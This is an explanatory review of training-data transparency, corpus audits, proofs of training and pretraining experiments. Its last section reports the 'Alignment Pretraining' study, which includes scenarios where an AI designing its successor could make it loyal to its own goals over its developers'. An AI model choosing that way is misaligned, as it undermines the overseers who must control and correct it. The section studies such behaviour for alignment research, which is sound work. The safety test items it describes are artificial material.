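Most of the 24 indicators would help only slightly in auditing a model's behaviour. For example, the name of the company that supplied the computing power is useful for studying the industry but almost no help in predicting what the model will do. The table shows six that matter more, with the number of entries that met each.

| Indicator | What an auditor could learn | Open-weight (of 27) | Fully open (of 14) |
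|---|---|---|---|
| Domain composition | The shares of news, code, social media and so on | 0 | 3 |
| Language composition | Where the model is likely to be weak | 2 | 0 |
| Public datasets | Which datasets to search | 1 | 8 |
| Processing techniques | How the developer filtered and changed the data | 6 | 14 |
| Model dependencies | Which models may have passed on their traits | 8 | 9 |
| Train-test overlap | Which test results may be inflated | 0 | 0 |

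By contrast, all 41 entries met the indicator for stages of training, and 37 met the one for data size. Only five of those 37 also met the standard for either languages or domains.

Some of the zeros reflect demanding standards rather than a complete lack of disclosure. To get credit for train-test overlap, a developer must report it for every capability test whose results it publishes. Meta scored 0 because it measured overlap for Llama 3.1 on important benchmarks but not all of them. It also scored 0 for computing power because it published a figure (3.8 × 10^25 operations) without explaining how it calculated it.

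Llama 1 has the opposite problem. Meta listed seven sources with their shares, from 67 percent for Common Crawl to 2 percent for Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. An auditor would value these percentages highly, but Meta received no credit for them under domain composition. It did receive the point for public datasets, which requires listing only the five largest sources and would have been awarded without the percentages.

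A zero also matters less when the data are available. None of the fully open models met the standard for language composition, but an auditor who can obtain the corpus can run a language detector on it. Auditors cannot do this for most open-weight models.

### Equal weights and easy points

Islam and Zaman count every indicator equally in the total, but acknowledge that the indicators are not equally important for every purpose. As in TEDI, a subject with more indicators carries more weight. Usage data and licensed data together have four indicators, while train-test overlap has one.

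This explains why Phi 4 scored lower than Phi 3. Phi 4 lost all four indicators on usage and licensed data and gained two on processing, although the processing indicators are more informative about behaviour. If an auditor counted only the six indicators in the table above plus processing methods and purposes, Phi 4 would rank higher, with a score of 3 against 1 for Phi 3.

Explicit weights, like those in the Dublin researchers' grades for EU summaries, would make such choices visible. Publishing the result for each indicator, as Islam and Zaman do, lets readers apply their own weights.

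Equal weights may also encourage companies to disclose whatever is easiest. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases open models, argued that the first edition of the Index overemphasised things companies could easily address on paper, and that a score would become a target. Access to a model's weights and training data, which EleutherAI considered the two most fundamental questions, was worth three points out of 100. The 2025 edition also has one indicator for open weights and two for access to data or the ability to replicate them. EleutherAI was not neutral, since the writers of its critique had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the models scored, or belonged to institutions involved in it. But the Index's own researchers had already warned that companies could game transparency, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) lists gaming and yes-or-no scoring among its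 limitations.

The 2025 results only partly fit this objection. Of the 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, the only one that a large majority of companies met was naming their computing provider, which Wan and colleagues call "especially easy" to disclose. Yet OpenAI stopped disclosing even that, which is hard to explain if it was trying to maximise its score. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. They also think copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data.

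IBM appears to have taken the score more seriously. Almost all of its answers follow the format of the researchers' examples, so it clearly wrote them to score well. It also described its training data well enough for others to replicate the data, because the test's criteria included this.

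## Dataset documents checked against the data they describe

Neither the scorers for the Transparency Index nor the evaluators in Dublin check a developer's statements against its corpus. Other researchers have compared the contents of downloadable datasets with their descriptions. Some descriptions were false, and others were true but gave readers little idea of what the data contained.

### C4 and its filters

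C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers extracted from the April 2019 release of Common Crawl to train a language model called T5. They published the code and described their filters, which removed, among other things, lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages containing any word on a public list of "bad" words. Running the code cost thousands of dollars, so most readers had only the description.

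Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put a copy of the C4 web corpus online and examined it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Patents.google.com supplied more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of that text was probably machine translation, some of it from badly scanned originals. US military sites supplied 34 million tokens. About half the pages in a sample were hosted in the United States. India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 3.4 percent as many.

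The corpus also contained parts of the tests that researchers use to evaluate models. For several text-generation tests, between 1.87 and 24.88 percent of the target answers appeared in C4 word for word. Among tests of language understanding, QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, had both the highest and lowest figures. C4 contained 53.6 percent of its sentences but only 1.8 percent of its questions, so the amount of contamination a researcher finds in QNLI depends on which part they check.

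The list of bad words had the most troubling effects. It removed about 8 percent of the pages that had passed the other filters, but 21 percent of the text, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31 percent belonged to clusters of mostly sexual material. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a statistical model and found that the list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. These estimates are rough because the model was trained on tweets, but the differences are large.

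These findings did not contradict Google's description. A reader who knew the rule could have guessed that it would remove some harmless pages, but could not have known which groups would lose the most. To measure that, Dodge and colleagues needed the removed pages, which are not in the corpus. They recommend that developers document their sources, the text they included, and the text they excluded. Experiments are needed to determine how such filtering affects a trained model.

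Dodge and colleagues also looked for a link between the corpus and a model's behaviour. They gave UnifiedQA, a model derived from T5, 294,000 questions, each requiring a choice between two ethnicities, and its answers tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab". The difference is in the same direction in the corpus and the model, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not show that one caused the other.

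### Duplicates and test questions at scale

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools for counting and searching, and ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora totalling 35 terabytes. To find duplicates, they computed a hash for each document, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and looked for repeated hashes. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the corpus behind Llama 1, were duplicates, as were about half of those in LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions.

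Duplicates made up over 60 percent of The Pile, another open corpus, but its makers had repeated some sources on purpose. An auditor therefore needs the documentation as well as the data to tell whether duplication is a fault or a decision.

C4 had no exact duplicates, as its makers intended. But when Elazar and colleagues plotted the lengths of its documents, they found that some lengths were unusually common because many pages were made from templates, such as entries from a phone-lookup site that differed only in the number. Calling C4 "deduplicated" is therefore correct in the sense that it has no exact copies, but misleads readers who take it to mean that the pages are all substantially different. Their tools also exposed bugs in the first attempt to remove duplicates from Dolma, a corpus still under construction, which its developers might otherwise have documented as if it had worked.

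In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable with an index less than half that size. They searched this text for questions from 24 tests. They split each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and calculated the share that appeared anywhere in the corpus. They called a question "dirty" if the share was 0.8 or above and "clean" if it was below 0.2. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions (or, for SQuAD, reading passages) in four of the corpora.

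| Test | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 | Common Crawl, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

AIME 2024 is newer than The Pile and DCLM-baseline, so it could only appear in the later crawls. The 10 percent figure for AIME 2024 represents three of its 30 questions. In DCLM-baseline, which was filtered from a decade of crawls, 83 percent of the dirty entries included the correct answer in the same format as the test. The method finds only exact matches, so it would count a reworded question as clean.

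Two Common Crawl releases a few weeks apart contained 2.7 and 33 percent of the sampled SQuAD passages, which shows why the Dublin evaluators wanted developers to name the version.

### Licences on hosting sites

The Data Provenance Initiative is a group of AI researchers and lawyers who trace where datasets came from. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. People often copy, combine and re-upload such datasets, and may lose or change the licence in the process. The auditors searched the original papers and repositories for a licence that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code, then compared it with the label on three websites where developers look for datasets.

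The counts below follow from the auditors' published cross-tabulation. A label counts as wrong if it puts the dataset in a different category of use (commercial, non-commercial or academic only) from the one the auditors found, or if they found no licence for the data.

| Site | Datasets with no licence label | Datasets with a label | Wrong labels | Labelled commercial, but actually restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
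| GitHub | 1,339 (72%) | 519 | 170 (33%) | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 1,289 (69%) | 569 | 309 (54%) | 122 |
| Papers with Code | 1,299 (70%) | 559 | 81 (14%) | 7 |

The auditors themselves found no licence for 31 percent of the datasets, so licence information missing from the site did exist elsewhere for most of the unlabelled datasets.

Mahari and colleagues report that the sites' labels were too permissive for 29 percent of datasets on GitHub, 27 percent on Hugging Face and 16 percent on Papers with Code. These figures include restricted datasets that had no label. The most dangerous kind of outright misstatement, shown in the last column of the table, affected at most 7 percent of the datasets. The abstract of the journal version, *A large scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, gives error rates above 50 percent, which fits the labels on Hugging Face but not on the other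 two sites. The auditors think contributors often mistook a code licence for a data licence.

Hugging Face had labels for slightly more datasets than Papers with Code, so it would have scored higher on completeness, but more than half of its labels were wrong.

The auditors' reference has limits. They accepted the creators' statements about licences without establishing whether the creators had the right to license the material. They also counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms make up 12 percent of the licences the auditors recorded, and lawyers dispute whether the terms bind people who did not generate the output.

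The auditors also recorded whether a model had generated the data. Models had generated data for 46 percent of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, compared with 13 percent of the commercial ones. This information would be more useful than the licences to an auditor looking for traits a model inherited from another, since a licence has no effect on how a model behaves.

The initiative later examined the websites whose text developers use in pretraining corpora. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied 14,000 web domains behind C4 and two similar corpora, using archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. In the last year of that period, the share of C4's text from sites that completely barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler rose to more than 5 percent. Among C4's largest sources,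 the share was more than 28 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4 and often conflicted with the same site's robots.txt. The initiative has since extended its audits to speech and video.

C4 did not change during those years, but a statement that its sources permit crawling would have become less accurate. Longpre and colleagues also show that audits need checking. They counted 15.9 million domains in C4, whereas Dodge and colleagues had written "more than 365 million domains" in their introduction. The table in Dodge and colleagues' paper gives 365 million as the number of documents.

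### Safety datasets, one language at a time

Developers often cite safety tests in a dozen or more languages as evidence that their models are safe for people who do not speak English. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (August 2026) examined what safety datasets contain for Hausa, Swahili and French in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*. They divided 21 resources into 25 "slices", each covering one language in one resource, and filled in 31 fields for each slice. They checked the fields against the original paper's methods section and tables, then the repository, then the released files.

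One of their main concerns was whether the people who labelled the data agreed with each other. The usual statistic is *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each marked 20 of the same 100 posts as hateful at random, they would be expected to both say "hateful" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time and both say "not hateful" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree that 6 posts are hateful and 66 are not, observed agreement is 0.72, only slightly above chance, and kappa is (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.125. They disagree about 28 of the 34 posts that at least one of them called hateful. If they had agreed that 16 posts were hateful and 76 were not, kappa would be 0.75.

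Those two values are close to the extremes that Onuoha and colleagues found. Kappa was 0.75 for the Hausa part of AfriHate, a collection of hateful and abusive tweets in African languages. It was 0.13 for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, a collection of extreme speech from several countries in which annotators classified passages as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Yet XTREMESPEECH is among the best-documented resources in the audit. Its creators recruited local fact-checkers as annotators and published a full data statement, a structured description similar to a datasheet. They also reported the low figure, but a reader who relied on the description of the whole collection could miss it.

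Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories more than the annotators. If trained local annotators cannot agree on whether a passage is exclusionary or dangerous, the distinction may not make sense in that setting. This is plausible, but some of the difference between 0.13 and 0.75 may come from the formula, because AfriHate used a version of kappa that assumes people choose every label equally often by chance. In the first example above, that version would give (0.72 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.44 instead of 0.125.

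Only six of the 25 slices had a published agreement figure for their own language. Other problems came to light only because the auditors opened the files or read individual tables:

- The paper on TukaBench, a set of prompts for testing whether models can be talked into harmful answers, describes 986 items in Hausa. The public release had 300.
- The repository for NaijaOffens advertises 17,150 annotated tweets, but the data folder does not exist.
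- The creators of UbuntuGuard, a benchmark for African languages, set a minimum translation score of 70. The Hausa policy documents scored 66.37 and they released them anyway. The Swahili ones, from the same process, scored 93.30.
- A Swahili collection of 101,014 items combines three earlier collections, so a developer who tests a model on all four is partly repeating the same test.

No dataset in the audit covered self-harm in Hausa. Because of gaps like this, a developer who trusts the claim of coverage may never find out that a model answers dangerous requests in one language and refuses them in another. Onuoha and colleagues cite a small test, with 14 prompts per language, in which models refused about 90 percent of the English prompts and 40 percent of the Hausa ones. They do not claim that poor datasets caused the difference, since they could not see what any company had trained on.

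Only one person rated each slice in their own audit, so they have no agreement figure for their ratings, which is the weakness they criticise. They also write that they dropped NaijaOffens, but it is still among the 25 slices.

### What each check required

The auditors all needed something more detailed than the description, and it was not always the full corpus.

| Statement in a description | What an auditor needs to check it |
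|---|---|
| The filter removes pages with offensive words | The removed pages |
| The corpus contains no duplicates | The text of every document |
| The licence allows commercial use | The creators' original paper or repository |
| The dataset has 986 items in Hausa | The released file |
| Trained annotators labelled the Swahili data | Two people's labels for the same Swahili items |

Outsiders have none of these for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI would have to release the data, let someone inspect it privately, or find a way to prove statements about it without revealing it.

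### Proving statements about hidden data

Some proposals check a developer's record of its training data by repeating parts of the training. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and records which data it used between each one and the next. A verifier with access to the data repeats a few of these steps and rejects the record if the results differ too much from the saved checkpoints. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes this for a public data trust that wants to know whether a developer also trained on other data. Checking every step would mean training the model again, so the verifier can only check a sample. A dishonest developer may also try to create a false record that passes the check.

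Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) made such cheating harder in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a model a "Proof-of-Training-Data". In their own protocol, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, and cannot pick a convenient one later. The verifier also checks the model's checkpoints, because a model temporarily fits data especially well just after training on them. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for a document the developer claims to have just used, the claim is suspect. In experiments, these checks caught all known attacks on earlier protocols of this type.

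*Zero-knowledge proofs* are more ambitious because the verifier never sees the data. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that ties the developer to the exact contents of a dataset without revealing them. The developer then proves mathematically that a statement about the committed data is true. *ZKBoost* (2026) sets out the properties such a proof must have: an honest developer can always convince the verifier, a developer without suitable data cannot, and the verifier learns nothing about the data beyond the truth of that statement.

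ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), applies this in two stages. First, the developer commits to the training data and the model's weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on the data or the weights. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents contain a certain test question, or what share of the text is in Hindi, and receive the number with a proof that it is correct. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that developers could use proofs of training to give assurances under the EU AI Act.

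The main obstacle is scale. According to the same framework, even the most efficient general-purpose proof systems cannot handle a computation as large as model training without heavy optimisation. *zkDL* (2023) is an early attempt at a specialised system for neural networks. *ZKBoost* covers XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and whose models are tiny compared with language models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs that a developer fine-tuned a language model only on permitted examples from a committed dataset, without skipping steps or exceeding the quotas in a usage policy. However, it covers only methods that adjust a small part of the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that recent work is beginning to formalise and prototype proofs of training, but none of these systems comes near the scale of pretraining a frontier model.

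Even if proofs were faster, somebody would have to establish the dataset's authenticity by other means, because a proof concerns only the dataset to which the developer committed (*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, 2026). A developer could commit to a file that lists a false licence or a false crawling date and then prove, correctly, that the file contains it. An auditor also couldn't use a commitment to C4 to find out what the list of bad words had removed unless Google had committed to the unfiltered pages as well.

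Auditors also have to know what to ask. A query for the largest sources would have revealed the patents in C4, but Elazar and colleagues recognised the phone-lookup pages by reading them. A trusted auditor with private access to the files could read them today, without cryptography, if the developer agreed or the law required it.

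## Pretraining experiments on data age, filtering and content

Dodge and colleagues found the same leaning in C4 and in a model derived from it, but they could not show that the corpus caused the model's leaning. To show that, researchers have to train models on corpora that differ in one property and compare them. This is expensive, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than GPT-6 Astra, but they are still the best evidence on whether any data-quality dimension affects a model's behaviour.

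### Data of different ages

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They varied the age of the data, the filters and the mix of sources, one at a time. For most tests they then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, so any systematic difference in the results had to come from pretraining.

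"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" tests the effect of data age with four versions of C4, which contain nothing collected after 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 respectively. It uses five tasks from news, Twitter and science that have separate training and test data for each year. Each year of difference between the pretraining data and the test data lowered scores by an average of 0.41 points, compared with 2.84 points for each year between the fine-tuning data and the test data. The loss from mismatched pretraining data was small, but fine-tuning did not remove it, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same year as the test data.

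Models performed worse when the test data were either older or newer than the pretraining data, and the loss was steeper when the test data were newer. For example, models pretrained on data up to 2022 did worse on material from the Obama years than models pretrained on earlier data. The age of the data had almost no effect on models with only 20 million parameters, so larger models may be more sensitive to it.

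Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, took smaller steps. They trained a separate model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of three web corpora that start in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. They measured *loss*, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Since text from some years is harder to predict, they compared each model with the one trained on the test year itself:

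excess loss(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the loss of a model trained on text from year *s* and tested on text from year *t*. If the 2015 model had a loss of 3.1 on text from 2020, and the 2020 model had 3.0, the excess would be 0.1. In all three corpora, the excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test. It was again larger when a model trained on older text was tested on newer text than the reverse.

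A web page's year partly reflects how Common Crawl works. Thomas and colleagues found the sharpest change in subject matter in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage. The quality scores used to filter two of the corpora stayed nearly constant over the years, so they would not have revealed the change.

Newer data are not always better. *TiC-LM* (2025) simulates a developer who receives 114 months of Common Crawl one month at a time. Models trained only on the new data forgot much of the older material unless the researchers mixed some of it back in. The effect of age can also depend on the task. When Thomas and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna dated questions, both models did worse on newer scientific citations and better on newer news stories.

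### Stated and effective cut-off dates

To apply these findings to a particular model, an auditor needs to know how old its data are. Many developers state a knowledge cut-off. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), stated dates range from June 2024 for OpenAI's gpt-oss to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models, while DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot appear to state none. Some developers give two dates. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data end in September 2025 and its post-training data in May 2026.

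A stated training cut-off can be accurate for the newest documents in a corpus but misleading about what the model learned. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's *effective cut-off* for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. They collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured each model's *perplexity* on every version. Perplexity, like loss, is lower when a model predicts a text well, so it should be lowest for the version most like the training data.

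For each month *m*, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the measurements and averaged the rest to get P(m). They put the averages on a scale from 0 to 1 so that they could compare the curves of different models:

relative perplexity(m) = [P(m) − lowest P] / [highest P − lowest P]

The effective cut-off is the month with the lowest score, 0. Cheng and colleagues advise treating it as approximate, because the lowest point is not always sharp.

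Models trained on The Pile had an effective cut-off of March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia in that corpus. RedPajama included a copy from March 2023, but the model trained on RedPajama matched Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the corpus and found that over 80 percent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. New Common Crawl releases contain many old pages, and the deduplication software had missed copies with small differences, sometimes only in spacing.

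The Pile avoided this problem by including its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A model trained on a deduplicated version had an earlier effective cut-off, even though most quality lists would count removing duplicates as an improvement.

The gap between the documented date and the effective cut-off can greatly change a timeliness score. If someone used RedPajama's model in June 2023, its Wikipedia text was three months old by the documented date. With the 24-month shelf life of the encyclopaedia in the invented corpus, the formula of Ballou and colleagues gives 1 − 3/24 = 0.875. The text was about 48 months old by the effective cut-off, which gives a score of 0.

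The method of Cheng and colleagues needs the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which developers of closed models seldom provide. More recent methods only require the model to answer questions. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models a date and repeatedly asked each for the market outcome. A model's effective cut-off was the last month for which it recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers. These cut-offs were up to eight months earlier than the stated ones. A model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cut-off, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025).

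*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. For most models, accuracy starts high in the early months, then declines and settles at a low level. The last column below gives the first month at that low level, estimated from a fitted curve.

| Model | Stated cut-off | First month at the low level |
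|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | None | June 2026 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. If Astra's training data had ended on 30 April, its accuracy should have reached the low level in May. It did so in June, which suggests that the data included some information about May. This fits OpenAI's public summary, which puts the end of crawling at about May 2026, so the summary was a better guide here than the stated cut-off. But a model's training data may still include individual facts from months when its accuracy is at the low level, so the result does not settle whether Astra was trained on some of the vulnerabilities from June to August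 that OpenAI used to test it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows why one date may not be enough. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the limit of its training data. The measured date matches the February date, although it is uncertain by several months. In its public summary for V4-Flash, as quoted in *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek says only that it collected some of the data no later than about May 2025. Jia estimates July 2025 for the same model. The two dates are compatible because DeepSeek's wording, like OpenAI's for Astra, sets no limit on the rest of the data.

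The measured dates predicted what GPT-5.6 Sol could recall, but were little help in predicting how well it would forecast. In another test, Li and colleagues asked for the quarterly earnings of 50 large American companies. Sol recalled 87 percent of the figures published before its decline began, but only 31 percent of those published after it reached the low level. When they gave Sol older financial data and asked it to forecast earnings, its errors also grew, but not significantly more than those of an older model.

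### Filters for quality and toxicity

Developers often filter web pages with a *classifier*, a program that sorts texts into categories. A quality classifier gives high scores to pages that resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia and books. A toxicity classifier flags insults, threats and profanity. Longpre and colleagues applied both kinds to C4 at several levels of strictness. They left out the list of bad words that had removed so much harmless text from the original C4.

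Quality and toxicity filters had nearly opposite effects. A quality filter that removed 9 percent of the data improved average performance on question-answering tests by 2.5 percent. A much stricter one that removed 54 percent still improved it by 0.7 percent. Quality filtering also made models better at recognising toxic text, but they produced more of it. The strictest toxicity filter, which removed 39 percent of the data, reduced toxic output but made models worse at recognising toxic text. It also lowered their question-answering performance by 2.7 percent, though some of that loss may have come from having less data.

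Books are one possible explanation for the extra toxic output. They get high quality scores because they are well edited, but they also contain more profanity and sex than the other sources. Books cannot be the whole explanation, because toxic output also rose when Longpre and colleagues removed the *highest*-quality pages. An auditor could not have predicted the effect on toxic output from the change in the corpus's average quality alone.

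Quality scores also predicted poorly which subjects would benefit from filtering. Academic and biomedical texts had some of the lowest scores, but performance on academic and biomedical questions improved most under the lightest filter, by about 6 percent each. Books had high scores, but performance on questions about books fell by 2.2 percent.

Longpre and colleagues then removed one group of sources at a time from The Pile. Models trained without books or the OpenWeb collection of web pages produced less toxic text, and those trained without Wikipedia produced more. A list of sources with their shares would therefore give an auditor some idea of what to expect from a model. But the list would be only a rough guide, even to the model's knowledge of a subject. Removing academic papers improved performance on academic questions by 2.2 percent, while removing Common Crawl reduced it by 5.9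 percent, probably because web pages cover so many academic topics.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, investigated what a quality classifier measures. An ideal classifier would give document *x* the score

score(x) = H(x) / [H(x) + W(x)]

where H(x) is how likely the document is in the trusted collection and W(x) is how likely it is in the web crawl. Suppose that H and W are 20 and 10 for one document, and 10 and 1 for another. The scores are 0.67 and 0.91. The filter prefers the second document because it is so unlike the rest of the web, although the first is twice as typical of the trusted collection.

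Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on filtered data. Stricter filtering usually made the models better at answering school science questions, but it often made them worse at predicting text from the trusted collection, sometimes worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The filter helps mainly by removing noise, and the text it keeps need not be much like the trusted text.

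The researchers also tested whether the scores rank documents by quality in a stricter sense. If the scores did, a model trained on cleaner text should do better even when tested on dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This happened when the researchers mixed clean and dirty documents in different proportions, but not when they divided the data by the classifier's scores. They conclude that the scores mostly reflect style or subject.

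### Toxic data and later detoxification

People mostly use models after post-training, so a filter's effect on a pretrained model may not be the effect users see. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. They trained two models on each mixture and then tried several ways to make them less toxic.

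The simplest method was a prompt asking for respectful answers. *Steering* shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two tests, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan |
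|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Training on 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic. After every treatment, however, the model trained on them was less toxic than the one trained without them. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up about 10 percent of the training data. Above that share, toxicity rose but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan.

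Li and colleagues think that a model which has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly. Researchers can describe concepts inside a model as directions in a space with many dimensions. A model with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap, so a change to one concept disturbs others. They measure this overlap for concept *i* as

entanglement(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| for any other concept *j*

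where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a tiny artificial model, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the researchers added more examples of it. In the larger models, classifiers that read the internal activity detected toxicity slightly more accurately if the training data had included 4chan. This fits the explanation without proving it.

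The steering results look better than they are because strong steering makes a model worse at predicting text in general, and this effect was larger for the model trained on 4chan. A fairer comparison is between two models with about the same loss on ordinary text. The model trained on 4chan had a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the model trained without 4chan had a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. The first model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing because the two models had nearly equal losses and the one trained on 4chan was clearly less toxic on both tests.

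*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological threats kept dangerous knowledge out of models, even when people later tampered with them. Toxicity may be a special case, because the paper also cites two studies in which filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made models less robust to attack.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a model that has never seen medical text can learn to refuse medical questions by telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones, whereas toxicity is harder to recognise because the same words also appear in harmless contexts. Even for medicine, removing individual words and word fragments made refusal easier to teach, but removing whole documents did not.

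Filtering does not guarantee safe output either. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data from which every image that any judge flagged as suspicious had been removed. The generators still produced some unsafe images, and further training on only safe data made the problem worse.

### Text about AI

Pretraining corpora contain much writing about AI, from research papers to science fiction in which machines turn on their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether such text affects a model's *alignment*, meaning how far the model behaves as people intend. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI.

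Tice and colleagues pretrained one model on the ordinary data. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9 percent of the pretraining text. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose the aligned action in one model's synthetic documents and the misaligned action in the other's. The researchers also tried adding such documents only near the end of training.

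The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on questions for which the researchers had generated matching documents. For the last column, they told each model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

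| Text about AI in the corpus | After pretraining (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9 | 27.7 |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned AIs added in the last tenth | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| Aligned AIs added at the very end | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned AIs added in the last tenth | 67.2 | 42.3 |
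| Misaligned AIs added at the very end | 73.5 | 42.6 |

Adding documents about aligned AIs reduced misaligned choices much more than filtering did. These choices also fell from 40 to 6 percent on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

The benefit survived post-training (supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then DPO), though the gap between the baseline and the model trained with aligned text throughout shrank from about 36 percentage points to 24. Adding misaligned text throughout training left the model *less* misaligned than the baseline after post-training, while adding it only near the end left the model more misaligned.

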